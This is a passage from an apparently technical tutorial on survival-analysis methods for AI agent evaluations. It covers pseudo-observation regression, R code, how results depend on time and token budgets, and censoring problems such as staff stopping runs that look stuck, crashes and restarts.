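Pseudo-observations came first or tied for first each time. But Overgaard also worked out the variance for the chance of the event in the lower-risk group in the same setting. If censoring happens before about 55% of the way to the target time, weighting the whole contribution has the lowest variance and pseudo-observations have the highest. He adds that his simulations may have favoured pseudo-observations by placing more of the censoring late.

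The choice of method matters little for an evaluation with a few configurations and no other features. Calculating the weights or pseudo-observations separately for each configuration gives all three methods the same large-sample variance. The choice matters more with continuous features, such as the number of parameters or the length of the task description.

### Fitting the model in R

Several maintained packages for the statistical language R can do this analysis. The most convenient is eventglm, which calculates the pseudo-observations and fits the regression in one step. Suppose the table `runs` has one row per run. Its columns are the two features, `hours` for the observed time, and `ended`, which is 1 if the run ended by itself and 0 if the evaluator stopped it.

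```r
library(eventglm)

# the last completion before the 8-hour limit
t8 <- max(runs$hours[runs$ended == 1])

# effects on the chance of finishing by 8 hours
fit <- cumincglm(Surv(hours, ended) ~ large + reasoning,
                 time = t8, data = runs)
confint(fit)                      # sandwich variance
vcov(fit, type = "corrected")     # corrected variance

# both target times, with separate effects at each
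both <- cumincglm(Surv(hours, ended) ~ tve(large) + tve(reasoning),
                  time = c(4, t8), data = runs)
```

The target time is `t8` instead of 8 because eventglm does not accept a time later than the last observed event. The estimate is the same, since the Kaplan-Meier curve is flat from the last completion to hour 8. The default link is the identity, and `link = "logit"` or `link = "cloglog"` changes it. The function fits one shared effect for all target times unless `tve()` marks the effect as time-varying. The corrected variance is available only for a single target time.

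If agents can submit wrong answers, the status column has to be a factor (R's type for categories) whose first level means "stopped by the evaluator", followed by levels for correct and wrong endings. Adding `cause = "correct"` then makes the function use the Aalen-Johansen estimate. The manual, Sachs and Gabriel's *Regression Models for Event History Outcomes* (2025), also describes an `id` argument for data with several rows per subject.

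Analysts who want to see or reuse the pseudo-observations can calculate them separately. In the survival package, `pseudo()` uses the infinitesimal jackknife, according to its R Documentation page, *pseudo {survival}*. By default, it returns pseudo-observations for the probability that a run is still unfinished, so subtracting them from 1 gives those for the probability that it has finished. In the prodlim package, `jackknife()` does the ordinary leave-one-out calculation. Gerds, in *jackknife*, notes that the older pseudo package seems a little faster in small samples but is much slower in large ones. The pseudo package is still available, and its manual, Pohar Perme and Gerster's *Computes Pseudo-Observations for Modeling*, includes code for several target times.

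`lm()` can fit the regression for a single target time with the identity link, and `geese()` from the geepack package handles other links or several target times. Therneau warns that `geese()` gives wrong standard errors, with no error message, if each subject's rows are not next to each other in the table. In his example with 23 leukaemia patients and two target times, the standard error of the treatment effect was 0.136 with the rows in the wrong order and 0.171 after sorting. He prefers `svyglm()` from the survey package, which identifies each subject's rows by an explicit label.

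## One time budget, several budgets, and times beyond the longest budget

In the 400-run example, the evaluator could have ignored the runs with short budgets and lost little precision. If every run has a budget at least as long as the target time, pseudo-observation regression gives the same answer as ordinary regression. It becomes useful when some budgets end before the target time. It can't estimate results at times beyond the longest budget.

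### When every run reaches the target time

Suppose the evaluator follows each of $n$ runs until it ends or until the target time $t$, whichever comes first. Before $t$, runs leave observation only by finishing. The number under observation just before one completion time is therefore whatever was left after the previous one, $r_{j+1}=r_j-d_j$, and the Kaplan-Meier product cancels:

$$\hat S(t)=\frac{r_1-d_1}{r_1}\cdot\frac{r_2-d_2}{r_2}\cdots\frac{r_m-d_m}{r_m}=\frac{r_m-d_m}{n}=1-\frac{N}{n}.$$

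Here $N$ is the number of runs that finished by $t$, and $r_1=n$, so the estimated chance of finishing by $t$ is $N/n$. This is the mean of the $Y_i(t)$, and the leave-one-out formula applied to a mean recovers each value being averaged, so $\hat\theta_i=Y_i(t)$. The same holds for correct completion, because without censoring the Aalen-Johansen estimate is also a proportion of runs.

Every pseudo-observation is then exactly 0 or 1, so the regression is an ordinary regression on a yes-or-no outcome, and standard logistic regression can fit it. *DNNSurv* (2019), which trains neural networks on pseudo-observations, also notes that with complete data one could model the outcome directly with a logit link. The sandwich estimator no longer overestimates the variance, because each value depends on only one run. The analysis doesn't need independent censoring either, since no outcome is missing.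 Configurations may have different budgets, as long as no budget is shorter than $t$.

The waiting game that Bogdanov and colleagues studied is of this kind, so their Kaplan-Meier curves are plain counts of the agents that had not yet claimed.

### Shorter limits applied to recorded runs

A single long budget also covers every earlier target time if the harness records when each run ended. Two evaluations have used recorded runs this way.

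*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes to write a static-analysis checker, a program that scans source code for a particular kind of defect. It tested seven models in three harnesses on 300 tasks, three times each. It then applied cutoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes to the recorded runs, counting only checkers the agent had completed by then. The average success rate was 7.24% at 10 minutes, 26.05% at 30 and 32.30% at 50. The 40-minute cutoff kept 93.02% of the successes, so the last ten minutes added only 2.25 percentage points.

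The averages conceal large differences between configurations. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the 21.

| Model and harness | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | 50 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Code | 10.0 | 23.7 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Code | 1.0 | 12.7 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.6, Hermes Agent | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes Agent | 3.0 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 19.7 | 25.0 |

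In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.6 leads GLM-5.2 by 11 points at 20 minutes and by 1 point at 50 minutes. In Hermes Agent, GPT-5.6 leads Qwen3.8-Max until 40 minutes and then falls behind. A regression with a separate model effect at each target time would describe these changes using only the zeros and ones.

The other evaluation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), in which government AI safety institutes and similar offices tested agents together. Its cybersecurity part tested two unnamed open models, Model E and Model F, on tasks that require finding a hidden string in a computer system. Forty tasks came from Cybench, a hard benchmark, and 79 came from Intercode, an easier one. The institutes made ten attempts per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and further runs with a limit of 5 million.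 They then simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens, counting an attempt as a success only if it had originally succeeded and had used no more tokens than the simulated limit.

Both models reached the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model F solved more than half of its Intercode attempts within 125,000 tokens, but the success rate on Cybench was barely 5% at 150,000 tokens.

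The counting rule is correct up to 2.5 million tokens. Above that, it has a flaw if the simulation pools both sets of runs, as the description suggests. A run stopped at 2.5 million tokens then counts as a failure at 4 million, although its outcome there is unknown. On Cybench this affects Model E much more than Model F. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed runs, but Model F did so in only 19%, because it usually called a tool for giving up long before. Giving up is a competing event, so those runs are known failures at any later limit. For limits above 2.5 million, the institutes could have used the 5-million-token runs alone or calculated pseudo-observations from both sets. The error is probably small here, since the success rate was barely higher in the runs with 5 million tokens.

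Both evaluations are of agents that worked under the original limit. Using the results as forecasts for shorter limits requires assuming budget invariance, which He and colleagues say they did not test.

### Budgets shorter than the target time

Some runs may end early even if the evaluator gives them all the same time budget. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's record of past steps, limits both time and steps. On a benchmark of software repairs, several configurations with the model GLM often reached the time limit, while several with Devstral often reached the step limit. When the analysis measures time, a run that uses up its steps after 20 minutes has a 20-minute budget, whatever the nominal time limit.

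Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, deliberately varied the budget, setting it to 5, 10 or 20 minutes of clock time. Their agents worked on four scientific tasks, each with a specialist model available, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. They limited time rather than steps because a single step can be anything from reading a file to training a specialist model. They crossed the three budgets with three model sizes, three reasoning modes, four amounts of information about the specialist model, and four versions of an instruction to check the answer. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 main runs.

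A run completes if the agent submits an answer before its budget runs out, and 19.3% of the runs did not complete. Among completed runs, Wiedmann and colleagues distinguish those that score clearly above a trivial baseline, which are labeled as passing in the table. The table's last column is the product of the other two.

| Task | Completed within budget | Passed, among completed | Completed and passed |
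|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshifts | 76.3% | 46.2% | 35% |
| Astronomy questions | 95.3% | 95.3% | 91% |
| DNA promoters | 89.3% | 99.5% | 89% |
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 91.3% | 56% |

None of these figures is the chance that a run finishes by a stated time. The 61.7% for RNA folding is an average over runs with budgets of 5, 10 and 20 minutes, so it depends on the study's mix of budgets. The average running times also depend on that mix. The 476-second average for RNA folding includes runs that the harness stopped at 5 or 10 minutes, many of which would have gone on longer.

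An analyst who wants the chance of passing by 20 minutes needs one row per run, with these columns:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| task | one of the four tasks |
| minutes | clock time until the run ended or the harness stopped it |
| status | stopped, passed, or submitted without passing |
| model | small, medium or large |
| information, reasoning, verification | the level of each setting |
| budget | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |

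Because completion differs so much between tasks, it makes sense to calculate the Aalen-Johansen estimate and the pseudo-observations separately for each one. A suitable regression is then

$$p_i(20)=\alpha_{\text{task}}+\beta_{\text{model}}+\beta_{\text{information}}+\beta_{\text{model}\times\text{information}}+\beta_{\text{reasoning}}+\beta_{\text{verification}},$$

where each term takes the value for the level that run $i$ has. With this identity link, the coefficients are differences in the chance of passing within 20 minutes. The model has an interaction because, in the original analysis of scores, the combination of model size and information was the strongest interaction on two of the three tasks that analysis covered.

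The regression omits the budget because, under budget invariance, the budget affects only how long the harness observes a run. The crossed design also makes the budget unrelated to every other setting, since each combination of settings has the same number of runs at 5, 10 and 20 minutes. This is the strict condition that the large-sample theory requires, which *Confirmatory prediction-driven RCTs in comparative effectiveness settings for cancer treatment* calls completely independent censoring. The design meets this condition here, which is seldom possible in evaluations.

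Each task has 2,160 runs. All of them contribute to the estimate for the first five minutes, 1,440 to the next five, and 720 to the last ten. If the target time were 5 minutes, every outcome would be known and logistic regression on all 8,640 runs would be enough. With a target time of 20 minutes, outcomes are unknown only for the runs stopped at 5 or 10 minutes, fewer than 1,700 in total.

The regression would also avoid a problem in the published analysis, which scores only completed runs. A score of 1 means that the agent matched the specialist model, and 0 that it did no better than the general model alone. For the small model, the average score fell by 0.067 between the shortest and the longest budget. More time may have made the agents' work worse, or it may only have allowed weak, slow runs to finish. When Wiedmann and colleagues compared only settings that had completed runs under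 all three budgets, the drop shrank to 0.045. It disappeared when they required at least three completed runs under each budget, so part of the drop is a selection effect. The chance of passing by 20 minutes avoids this problem because every run counts towards it.

### Random budgets and the cost of precision

Long runs use a lot of compute, and many of them end without a result. An evaluator can save compute by giving the full budget to only some runs, chosen at random. Random choice makes the cutoff independent of the features and of how the run would have gone, much as the crossed design does. However, it leaves the evaluator with less data on what happens late in a run.

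Suppose a share $r$ of the runs gets the long budget $t$ and the others get a short budget $s$. Let $S$ be the share of runs still going at $s$, and $p$ the chance that such a run finishes by $t$. In large samples, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of finishing by $t$ has the variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[(1-p)^2\,S(1-S)+\frac{S\,p(1-p)}{r}\right].$$

The left term is the uncertainty about the time up to $s$, and every run helps reduce it. The right term is the uncertainty about what happens after $s$, and it grows as $r$ shrinks.

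In an invented example, half of an agent's runs finish within 2 hours, taking 1 hour on average. Only a tenth of the rest finish by hour 8, taking 4 hours on average, so the chance of finishing by hour 8 is 0.55. The evaluator has 430 hours of agent time available.

| Share of runs with 8 hours | Number of runs | Followed past hour 2 | Standard error at 2 hours | Standard error at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
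| All | 100 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| A third | 177 | 29 | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| A tenth | 242 | 12 | 0.032 | 0.052 |

If every run gets 8 hours, about 63% of the agent time goes to runs that keep working from hour 2 to hour 8 without finishing. Giving only a third of the runs the full budget frees enough time for 77 more runs, and both estimates become more precise. If only a tenth get the full budget, too few runs are left to show what happens after hour 2, and the estimate at 8 hours gets worse again.

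The share that gives the most precision for a fixed amount of agent time is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{p\,c}{(1-p)\,S(1-S)\,m}},$$

where $c$ is the average time a run uses up to the short limit and $m$ is the average extra time used by a run followed past it. In the example $c$ is 1.5 hours and $m$ is 5.6 hours, so the best share is 0.35. A result above 1 means that every run should get the full budget. This would happen if half of the runs still going at hour 2 finished by hour 8, instead of a tenth. Short budgets therefore save the most when few late runs succeed, which an evaluator can roughly check with a small pilot.

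The evaluator does not have to fix the budgets in advance. They can start all runs the same way and, at hour 2, choose at random which unfinished ones continue. The choice must not depend on how promising a run looks.

Lotan and colleagues also have to ration compute, because observing the time to success for every task would take too much of it. In their system, the agent first carries out the user's task. The system then uses a limited budget for additional execution to learn more about the time to success.

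### Times beyond the longest budget

Suppose every run has an 8-hour budget and someone asks for the chance of finishing within 16 hours. The records contain the completion times up to hour 8 and the number of runs that the evaluator stopped then. Two invented agents can produce such records with exactly the same probabilities and still have very different chances later on:

| Chance of finishing by | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
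|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that keeps making progress | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Agent that is stuck after hour 8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the curves agree at every moment up to hour 8, then any calculation on the records, including pseudo-observations, has the same distribution for both agents. More runs would not help. Statisticians say that the chance of finishing by 16 hours is not identified. The data show only that it lies between 0.50, if no stopped run would have finished by then, and 1, if all of them would have.

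If a program extends the Kaplan-Meier curve as a flat line past hour 8, the pseudo-observations for 16 hours are the same as those for 8 hours, and the regression presents 8-hour results as 16-hour results without an error message. Data can also run out for just one configuration. If only the large model gets 16 hours, there are no records of the small model after hour 8, but a regression on pooled pseudo-observations still produces an estimate for it, based on how the large model behaved.

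In CheckerBench's Hermes Agent harness, Qwen3.8-Max gained 5.3 points in the last ten minutes and GPT-5.6 gained nothing. Qwen3.8-Max may well be further ahead at 60 minutes, but that is a guess about how the two curves would continue.

A parametric model makes such a guess explicit. The analyst assumes that completion times follow a particular family of curves, estimates its parameters from the observed period, and reads off the value at a later time. *Bayes DistNet* (2020), which predicts how long computer programs run, describes the usual way to include stopped runs. A run that finished contributes the density $f$ at its completion time, and a run stopped at $c_i$ contributes the probability $S$ of lasting longer than that:

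$$L(\beta)=\prod_i f(t_i\mid\beta)^{\Delta_i}\,S(c_i\mid\beta)^{1-\Delta_i}.$$

This avoids an error that *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) found in most earlier work in that field. That work treated stopped programs as if they had finished at the limit, so it predicted running times that were too short. But the likelihood contains no information about the curve after the last cutoff, so the curve's shape there depends on which family is chosen. The next table shows three families, with parameters chosen so that each curve passes through 0.40 at hour 4 and 0.50 at hour 8.

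| Assumed family | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Lognormal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Constant hazard, but some runs never finish | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Data from the observed period can sometimes rule out a family. At one hour, the Weibull curve is at 0.24 and the curve with runs that never finish is at 0.16, a difference that a few hundred runs would reveal. The lognormal curve is at 0.22, which is much harder to distinguish from the Weibull. A family that fits well for eight hours can still be wrong afterwards, for example if agents run out of room for their notes at hour 10.

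*The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) addresses this choice for a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas and sometimes does better when restarted. One model picked the type of distribution for each formula, and another predicted the parameters. Of the sets of candidate types tested, lognormal together with Weibull worked best. The researchers could compare the candidates by how well the resulting restart times performed. An evaluator who extrapolates past the longest budget can't make a comparable check without running some agents for longer.

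The joint testing exercise did run its agents for longer. With the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Model E solved roughly a tenth of its Cybench attempts, and about 81% of the failures had hit the limit. From these runs alone, its success rate at 5 million tokens could have been anywhere from about 10% to about 83%. The rate barely rose in the runs with 5 million tokens, even though most of the failures had hit the lower limit. The institutes concluded that Model E had been using its tokens unproductively.

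## The independent-censoring assumption and how it fails for agent runs

If an evaluator assigns time budgets at random, the cutoff doesn't depend on the agent or the task. Most evaluations set budgets in other ways. An evaluator may give a weaker model less time because they don't expect it to use more. Staff may also stop a run that seems to be repeating the same steps, and servers sometimes crash. A regression on pseudo-observations can then give a wrong answer with a small standard error, so the analyst needs to know what ended each run.

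### What the method requires

The basic assumption is

$$C\perp(T,J,X),$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". A run's censoring time must carry no information about its completion time, kind of ending or features. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity Score Weighting Analysis of Survival Outcomes Using Pseudo-observations*, note that this often holds when observation stops only because a study has reached its planned end.

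Cox regression makes a weaker assumption, which allows budgets to depend on the features in the model as long as they carry no further information about the completion time ($C\perp T\mid X$). *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* gives a slightly weaker condition still. Among runs with the same features, the rate of finishing at any moment must be the same for runs still under observation as for all runs that would still be going without a budget. Whether this is plausible depends on which features the model includes.

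Pseudo-observations need the stronger assumption because the Kaplan-Meier estimate behind them ignores features. It uses all the runs still under observation to represent those that were cut off. If the large model's runs usually have longer budgets than the small model's, the runs that represent the missing outcomes come mostly from the large model.

There is also an observation requirement, which is that every group in the comparison has some chance of being observed up to the target time. Overgaard states both conditions for groups of runs, labelled $Z$, that share some features:

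$$C\perp(T,J,X)\mid Z,\qquad P(C\ge t\mid Z)>0.$$

Budgets may differ between groups if the analyst calculates the Kaplan-Meier estimate separately in each group. Within a group, budgets must be unrelated to everything else, and some must be at least as long as $t$.

Evaluators can check part of this because they know the preset budget even of a run that finished early. A table of budgets against each feature shows whether the two are related. If budgets are also independent of completion times, the runs that finished at hour 3 should have the same mix of budgets as all runs with budgets of at least three hours. In the 400-run example, half of the runs had 8-hour budgets, and so did half of those that finished by hour 4. If 70% of those early finishers had had 8-hour budgets, that would have suggested that budgets and completion times were related.

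Estimates can pass these checks and still be wrong. The usual justification for Kaplan-Meier is that runs stopped at hour 4 have the same prospects as runs still going then. Overgaard and Hansen explain in *On the assumption of independent right censoring* (2019) that knowing when follow-up was due to end helps an analyst judge the censoring times, but not whether the censored cases would have gone on like the others. They also prove that any record of times and endings is compatible with this condition, much as Tsiatis proved for competing events. Evidence for the condition therefore has to come from outside the record, for example from knowing how the evaluator chose the budgets and who could stop a run.

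They also show that the condition is not necessary. They construct an example in which the censored cases have different prospects from the rest, but the errors cancel and the Kaplan-Meier curve is still correct. An evaluator could not tell that this had happened.

### Budgets that differ by model

In an invented evaluation, Model A gets four hours per run and Model B gets eight.

| Model | Runs | Finished by 4 hours | Followed past 4 hours | Of these, finished by 8 hours |
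|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 | none observed |
| B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

In total, 80 of the 200 runs finished by hour 4, leaving 0.6 of them unfinished. Of the runs still followed after hour 4, half finished by hour 8, so the pooled estimate of the chance of finishing by then is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Each of the 80 Model A runs that the evaluator stopped gets a pseudo-observation of 0.5, so Model A's average is (20 × 1 + 80 × 0.5)/100 = 0.60.

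The 0.5 comes entirely from Model B's runs, because none of Model A's were observed after hour 4. Model A's true chance of finishing by hour 8 could be anything from 0.20, if none of the stopped runs would have finished by then, to 1.00, if all of them would have. The usual standard error for the 0.60 is only 0.02, because most of Model A's pseudo-observations are identical. The regression therefore reports a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.64, which is much narrower than the range the data allow.

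Cox regression allows budgets to depend on the model, but it doesn't solve the problem here. It estimates a hazard ratio of about 0.24 from the first four hours and assumes the ratio stays the same until hour 8. This gives Model A a chance of 0.32.

| Method | Model A by 8 hours | Model B by 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled pseudo-observations | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Cox regression | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| No assumption about unobserved outcomes | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.80 |

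The standard remedy is to calculate the pseudo-observations separately for each model. With these data, they cannot be calculated for Model A at eight hours, because Model A fails the observation requirement. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) mentions that adjusting the target time can help satisfy this requirement. At four hours every outcome is known, and the chances are 0.20 and 0.60.

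If the evaluator needs an answer at eight hours, they have to run Model A for longer, but they can continue only a sample of its unfinished runs. Suppose they randomly choose 20 of the 80 unfinished runs and continue them to hour 8, and 4 finish. The separate estimate for Model A is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 4/20 = 0.36. Its standard error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 if the evaluator had continued all 80.

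Pooling would still be wrong even though both models now meet the observation requirement. It gives about 0.44 for Model A and 0.84 for Model B, whose correct value is 0.80. Pooling now uses a mixture of both models' runs to represent Model A's stopped runs, which also affects Model B's pseudo-observations.

In eventglm, two extra arguments request the separate calculation:

```r
cumincglm(Surv(hours, ended) ~ large + reasoning,
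          time = t8, data = runs,
          model.censoring = "stratified",
          formula.censoring = ~ large)
```

Calculating pseudo-observations separately for each group becomes difficult when budgets depend on several features, because each group then contains few runs. In one of Overgaard's simulations with 192 cases and five yes-or-no features, the nominal 95% intervals from pseudo-observations contained the true value 97.7% of the time when each group had 24 cases. With six cases per group, this fell to 89.3%.

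Splitting runs into coarse groups can remove most of the error when budgets depend on a continuous feature, such as the length of the task description. Overgaard simulated 1,000 cases in which the rate of censoring was up to 2.72 times as high for some values of a feature as for others. Splitting the cases into two, four or eight groups by that feature reduced the maximum ratio within a group to 1.65, 1.28 and 1.13, respectively. With more groups, the average coefficients moved closer to those from uncensored data. With few groups, pseudo-observ regression came closer to those coefficients than the two weighted regressions did.

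### Weighted pseudo-observations

An alternative to forming groups is to model how the chance of being observed depends on the features. The weights $\hat W_j$ introduced earlier then use each run's own estimated chance of being observed, instead of a single Kaplan-Meier curve for all runs. The overall estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat W_jY_j,$$

and leaving out one run at a time gives the weighted pseudo-observations. A run of a kind that the evaluator often cuts off gets a larger weight when its outcome is known.

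The eventglm package can estimate the chance of being observed using a Cox model or an additive hazards model, in which each feature adds to the rate of censoring instead of multiplying it. Both assume that the censoring model is correct, as Sachs and Gabriel state in the manual. Schenk and colleagues warn that such methods are biased if it isn't. Evaluators who assign budgets by a known random rule can avoid this risk by using the actual probabilities.

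Weighting cannot make up for a missing group. In the original example, a Model A run has no chance of being observed until hour 8, so its weight is undefined. A Cox model for the censoring might still produce a weight by smoothing over several features, but the estimate would then be based on runs that don't resemble the missing ones.

### Runs that staff stop because they look stuck

Long runs are expensive, and someone watching the logs may see an agent repeat the same failing command for an hour. In another invented example, an agent makes 100 runs, each with an eight-hour budget, and 30 finish by hour 4. Staff then stop 30 unfinished runs that look hopeless, and 20 of the remaining 40 finish by hour 8.

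Kaplan-Meier estimates the chance of finishing by eight hours as 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. It assumes that half of the stopped runs would have finished by then, as half of the runs that continued did. If staff were right that the stopped runs would not have finished, the true chance is 0.50.

Estimating each model separately doesn't correct this error, because the runs that staff stop differ from other runs of the same model. It can even make equally good models look different. A second model might perform exactly as well as the first but have logs that are harder to read, so staff never notice when it is stuck. All its runs continue to hour 8, and 50 of 100 finish. The estimates are then 0.65 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, and the 15-point difference comes entirely from staff stopping runs of the first model.

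Without any assumption about the stopped runs, the chance lies between 0.50 and 0.80. The width of this range is the share of runs that staff stopped. The difference between the two models could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, so if the staff's judgement is in doubt, we can't tell from these data which model is better.

An analyst can calculate such bounds even when preset budgets also cut off some runs. They record each run that staff stopped as having ended at that moment, without a correct answer for the lower bound and with one for the upper bound. The Aalen-Johansen estimator then handles the remaining censoring as usual, and regressing each set of pseudo-observations gives its own fitted probabilities. To bound a difference between two models, the analyst has to combine the worst case for one with the best case for the other.

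The lower bound of 0.50 is also the chance that a run finishes if a company has staff watch its agents and stop the ones that look stuck. Being stopped is then one of the ways a run can fail, so it is a competing event, like a wrong submission.

Bounds are often too wide to be useful. A sensitivity analysis narrows them by making the assumption explicit and varying it. If $q$ is the chance that a stopped run would have finished by hour 8, the overall chance is

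$$0.50+0.30\,q.$$

| Assumed $q$ | Chance of finishing by 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 (the Kaplan-Meier assumption) | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

If a rival agent finishes 60% of its runs by eight hours, this agent is better only if $q$ exceeds one third. Someone who has read the logs can judge whether that is plausible. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* uses multiple imputation for the same purpose. This technique repeatedly fills in the unknown times at random under a stated assumption, then combines the results.

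It would be better to collect data on $q$, which staff could do by listing the hopeless runs and then letting a random few continue. If they continued 6 of the 30 and none finished, the estimated chance would be 0.50. But with only six runs, a $q$ as high as 0.39 would still produce six failures 5% of the time, so a chance of about 0.62 would remain possible.

### Weighting by the signs of progress

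Weighting can also help with stuck runs if the harness recorded what the staff saw. Suppose it logs how many of the task's tests the agent's program passes. Of the 70 runs still going at hour 4, 40 had not passed any tests. Staff stopped 30 of those 40 runs and none of the 30 that had passed at least one test.

| Runs still going at 4 hours | Number | Continued | Of these, finished by 8 hours | Weight of each continued run |
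|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test passed | 40 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| At least one test passed | 30 | 30 | 19 | 1 |

The single completion among the runs without a passed test counts four times, because only a quarter of such runs continued. The estimate is (30 + 4 × 1 + 19)/100 = 0.53. This is much closer to the true 0.50 than 0.65 was, but it is still too high because staff did not choose at random among the 40 runs that had not passed a test, as the weighting requires. They could read the logs, and the ten runs they let continue were slightly more promising than the 30 they stopped.

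Loe, Murray and Wu (2025), in *A Random Forest Inverse Probability Weighted Pseudo-Observation Framework for Alternating Recurrent Events*, use weights of this kind for a related selection problem. They wanted to estimate the time until people caring for patients with brain injuries became depressed. A carer who is already depressed can't become depressed, so people prone to depression are missing from the data more often than others. Loe and colleagues calculated pseudo-observations from the carers who were at risk, then divided each by the estimated probability that such a carer would be at risk.

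Their proof requires that the recorded variables explain the selection and the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The weights can use more variables than the regression. These should include a person's history, such as the time since their last episode, because this often predicts both the selection and the outcome. For agents, the weights could use the number of tests passed, repeated commands, and the time since the last change to a file. The regression would still contain only features known at the start, such as model size. Adding progress at hour 4 to the regression would change the question, because a better model may do better by making more progress in the first four hours.

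An automatic stopping rule makes the selection easier to explain but can make weighting impossible. If the harness stops every run that repeats a command 20 times, such runs have zero probability of continuing, so there are none left to weight. The evaluator could instead let one in five of these runs, chosen at random, continue and count each of them five times.

### A limit in hours and an outcome in tokens

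Evaluators may limit runs in one unit and report results in another. For example, they may stop runs after a set number of hours but want to know the chance of finishing within a million tokens, because tokens determine the price. Even if they assign the time limits at random, the censoring point in tokens is not independent of the number of tokens a run needs to finish.

Health economists face this problem when they estimate the total cost of treating a patient. Even if a study ends on a date unrelated to anyone's health, patients who need expensive care accumulate costs quickly, so they tend to have both a high cost when observation stops and a high total cost. This correlation biases a Kaplan-Meier curve of costs, although a curve of survival times from the same patients would be correct.

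Agents that write a lot correspond to the expensive patients. In an invented example, 200 runs would each take exactly six hours without a time limit. Half of them use 100,000 tokens an hour and need 600,000 in total, and the other half use 300,000 an hour and need 1.8 million. The true chance of finishing within a million tokens is 0.50. A coin toss gives each run a limit of four or eight hours, and half the runs of each kind get each limit.

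With time measured in tokens, the evaluator stops 50 of the slower-writing runs at 400,000 tokens. Of the 150 runs still under observation, 50 finish at 600,000. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share finished by a million tokens is therefore 50/150, or 0.33. The estimator uses all 150 remaining runs to represent the stopped ones, but 100 of the 150 write a lot and need three times as many tokens to finish.

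The solution is to keep the clock in the unit of the limit and treat the other unit as part of the outcome. A run succeeds if it finishes before using a million tokens, and passing a million tokens is a competing event. The Aalen-Johansen calculation in hours then goes as follows:

| Time | Event | Under observation just before | Share undecided just before | Added to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
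| 3 h 20 min | 100 runs pass a million tokens | 200 | 1 | |
| 4 h | the evaluator stops 50 runs | 100 | 0.5 | |
| 6 h | 50 runs finish within a million tokens | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The estimate is 0.50, as it should be. Pseudo-observations from this estimate can go into the usual regression, with the target time set late enough for every run to have either finished or passed a million tokens. The harness has to record when each run passed that mark. If some runs are so slow that they do neither within the longest limit, the data can't give the chance of finishing within a million tokens, but can still give the chance of finishing within both a million tokens and eight hours.

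The same approach works in the reverse case, where the limits are in tokens and the question is about hours. The analysis should then measure time in tokens and treat passing the target hour as a competing event.

Estimating each model separately removes only part of the dependence. In the timings that Li and colleagues collected, a limit of 100 steps would stop Hunyuan hy4 after almost four hours and MiniMax M3 after 38 minutes. Separate estimates would account for that difference, but runs of the same model also vary in speed. An agent waiting for a large program to compile uses few tokens in an hour, and it may be waiting because the task is long.

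An evaluator who sets both a token limit and a time limit, as METR does, can ask how often the agent finishes within four hours and the allowed tokens. A run that uses up its tokens before finishing then counts as a failure, and no censoring assumption is needed for it. If the question is instead how often the agent would finish within four hours with unlimited tokens, the outcome of a run that used up its tokens after two hours is unknown. When every run has the same token limit, the evaluator never observes what happens beyond it and can only compute bounds or do a sensitivity analysis.

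### Crashes and restarts

A crash is harmless to the analysis if it is unrelated to the agent or the task. Longer runs are more likely to be hit by such a crash, but this alone doesn't violate independent censoring, because in any given hour the crash is equally likely to hit a run that is about to finish and one that isn't.

An agent can cause a crash by filling the disk or using up the memory, and runs that crash this way were probably not going well. If the same crash would happen to a user, it is a competing event. When the cause is unclear, the analyst can treat the crashes as failures in one analysis and as censored in another, and check whether the conclusions change.

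The order of the runs can also matter. If an evaluator tests one model on Monday and another on Tuesday, a server failure on Tuesday cuts short only the second model's runs. Separate estimates for each model correct for this, and doing the runs in random order would prevent it.

Restarts can introduce bias even when crashes are random. METR writes that its runs should in theory take about a day but often need restarting because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If an evaluator restarts a crashed run from the beginning and deletes the first attempt, the dataset will contain too many short runs.

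Suppose an agent takes either 2 or 10 hours on a task, with equal probability on each attempt, and 10% of the runs in progress crash in any two-hour period. A short attempt finishes with probability 0.90 and a long one with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the evaluator restarts until an attempt finishes and keeps only that one, short attempts make up 0.90/(0.90 + 0.59) = 60% of the data. The chance of finishing by eight hours therefore appears to be 0.60, when it is really 0.50.

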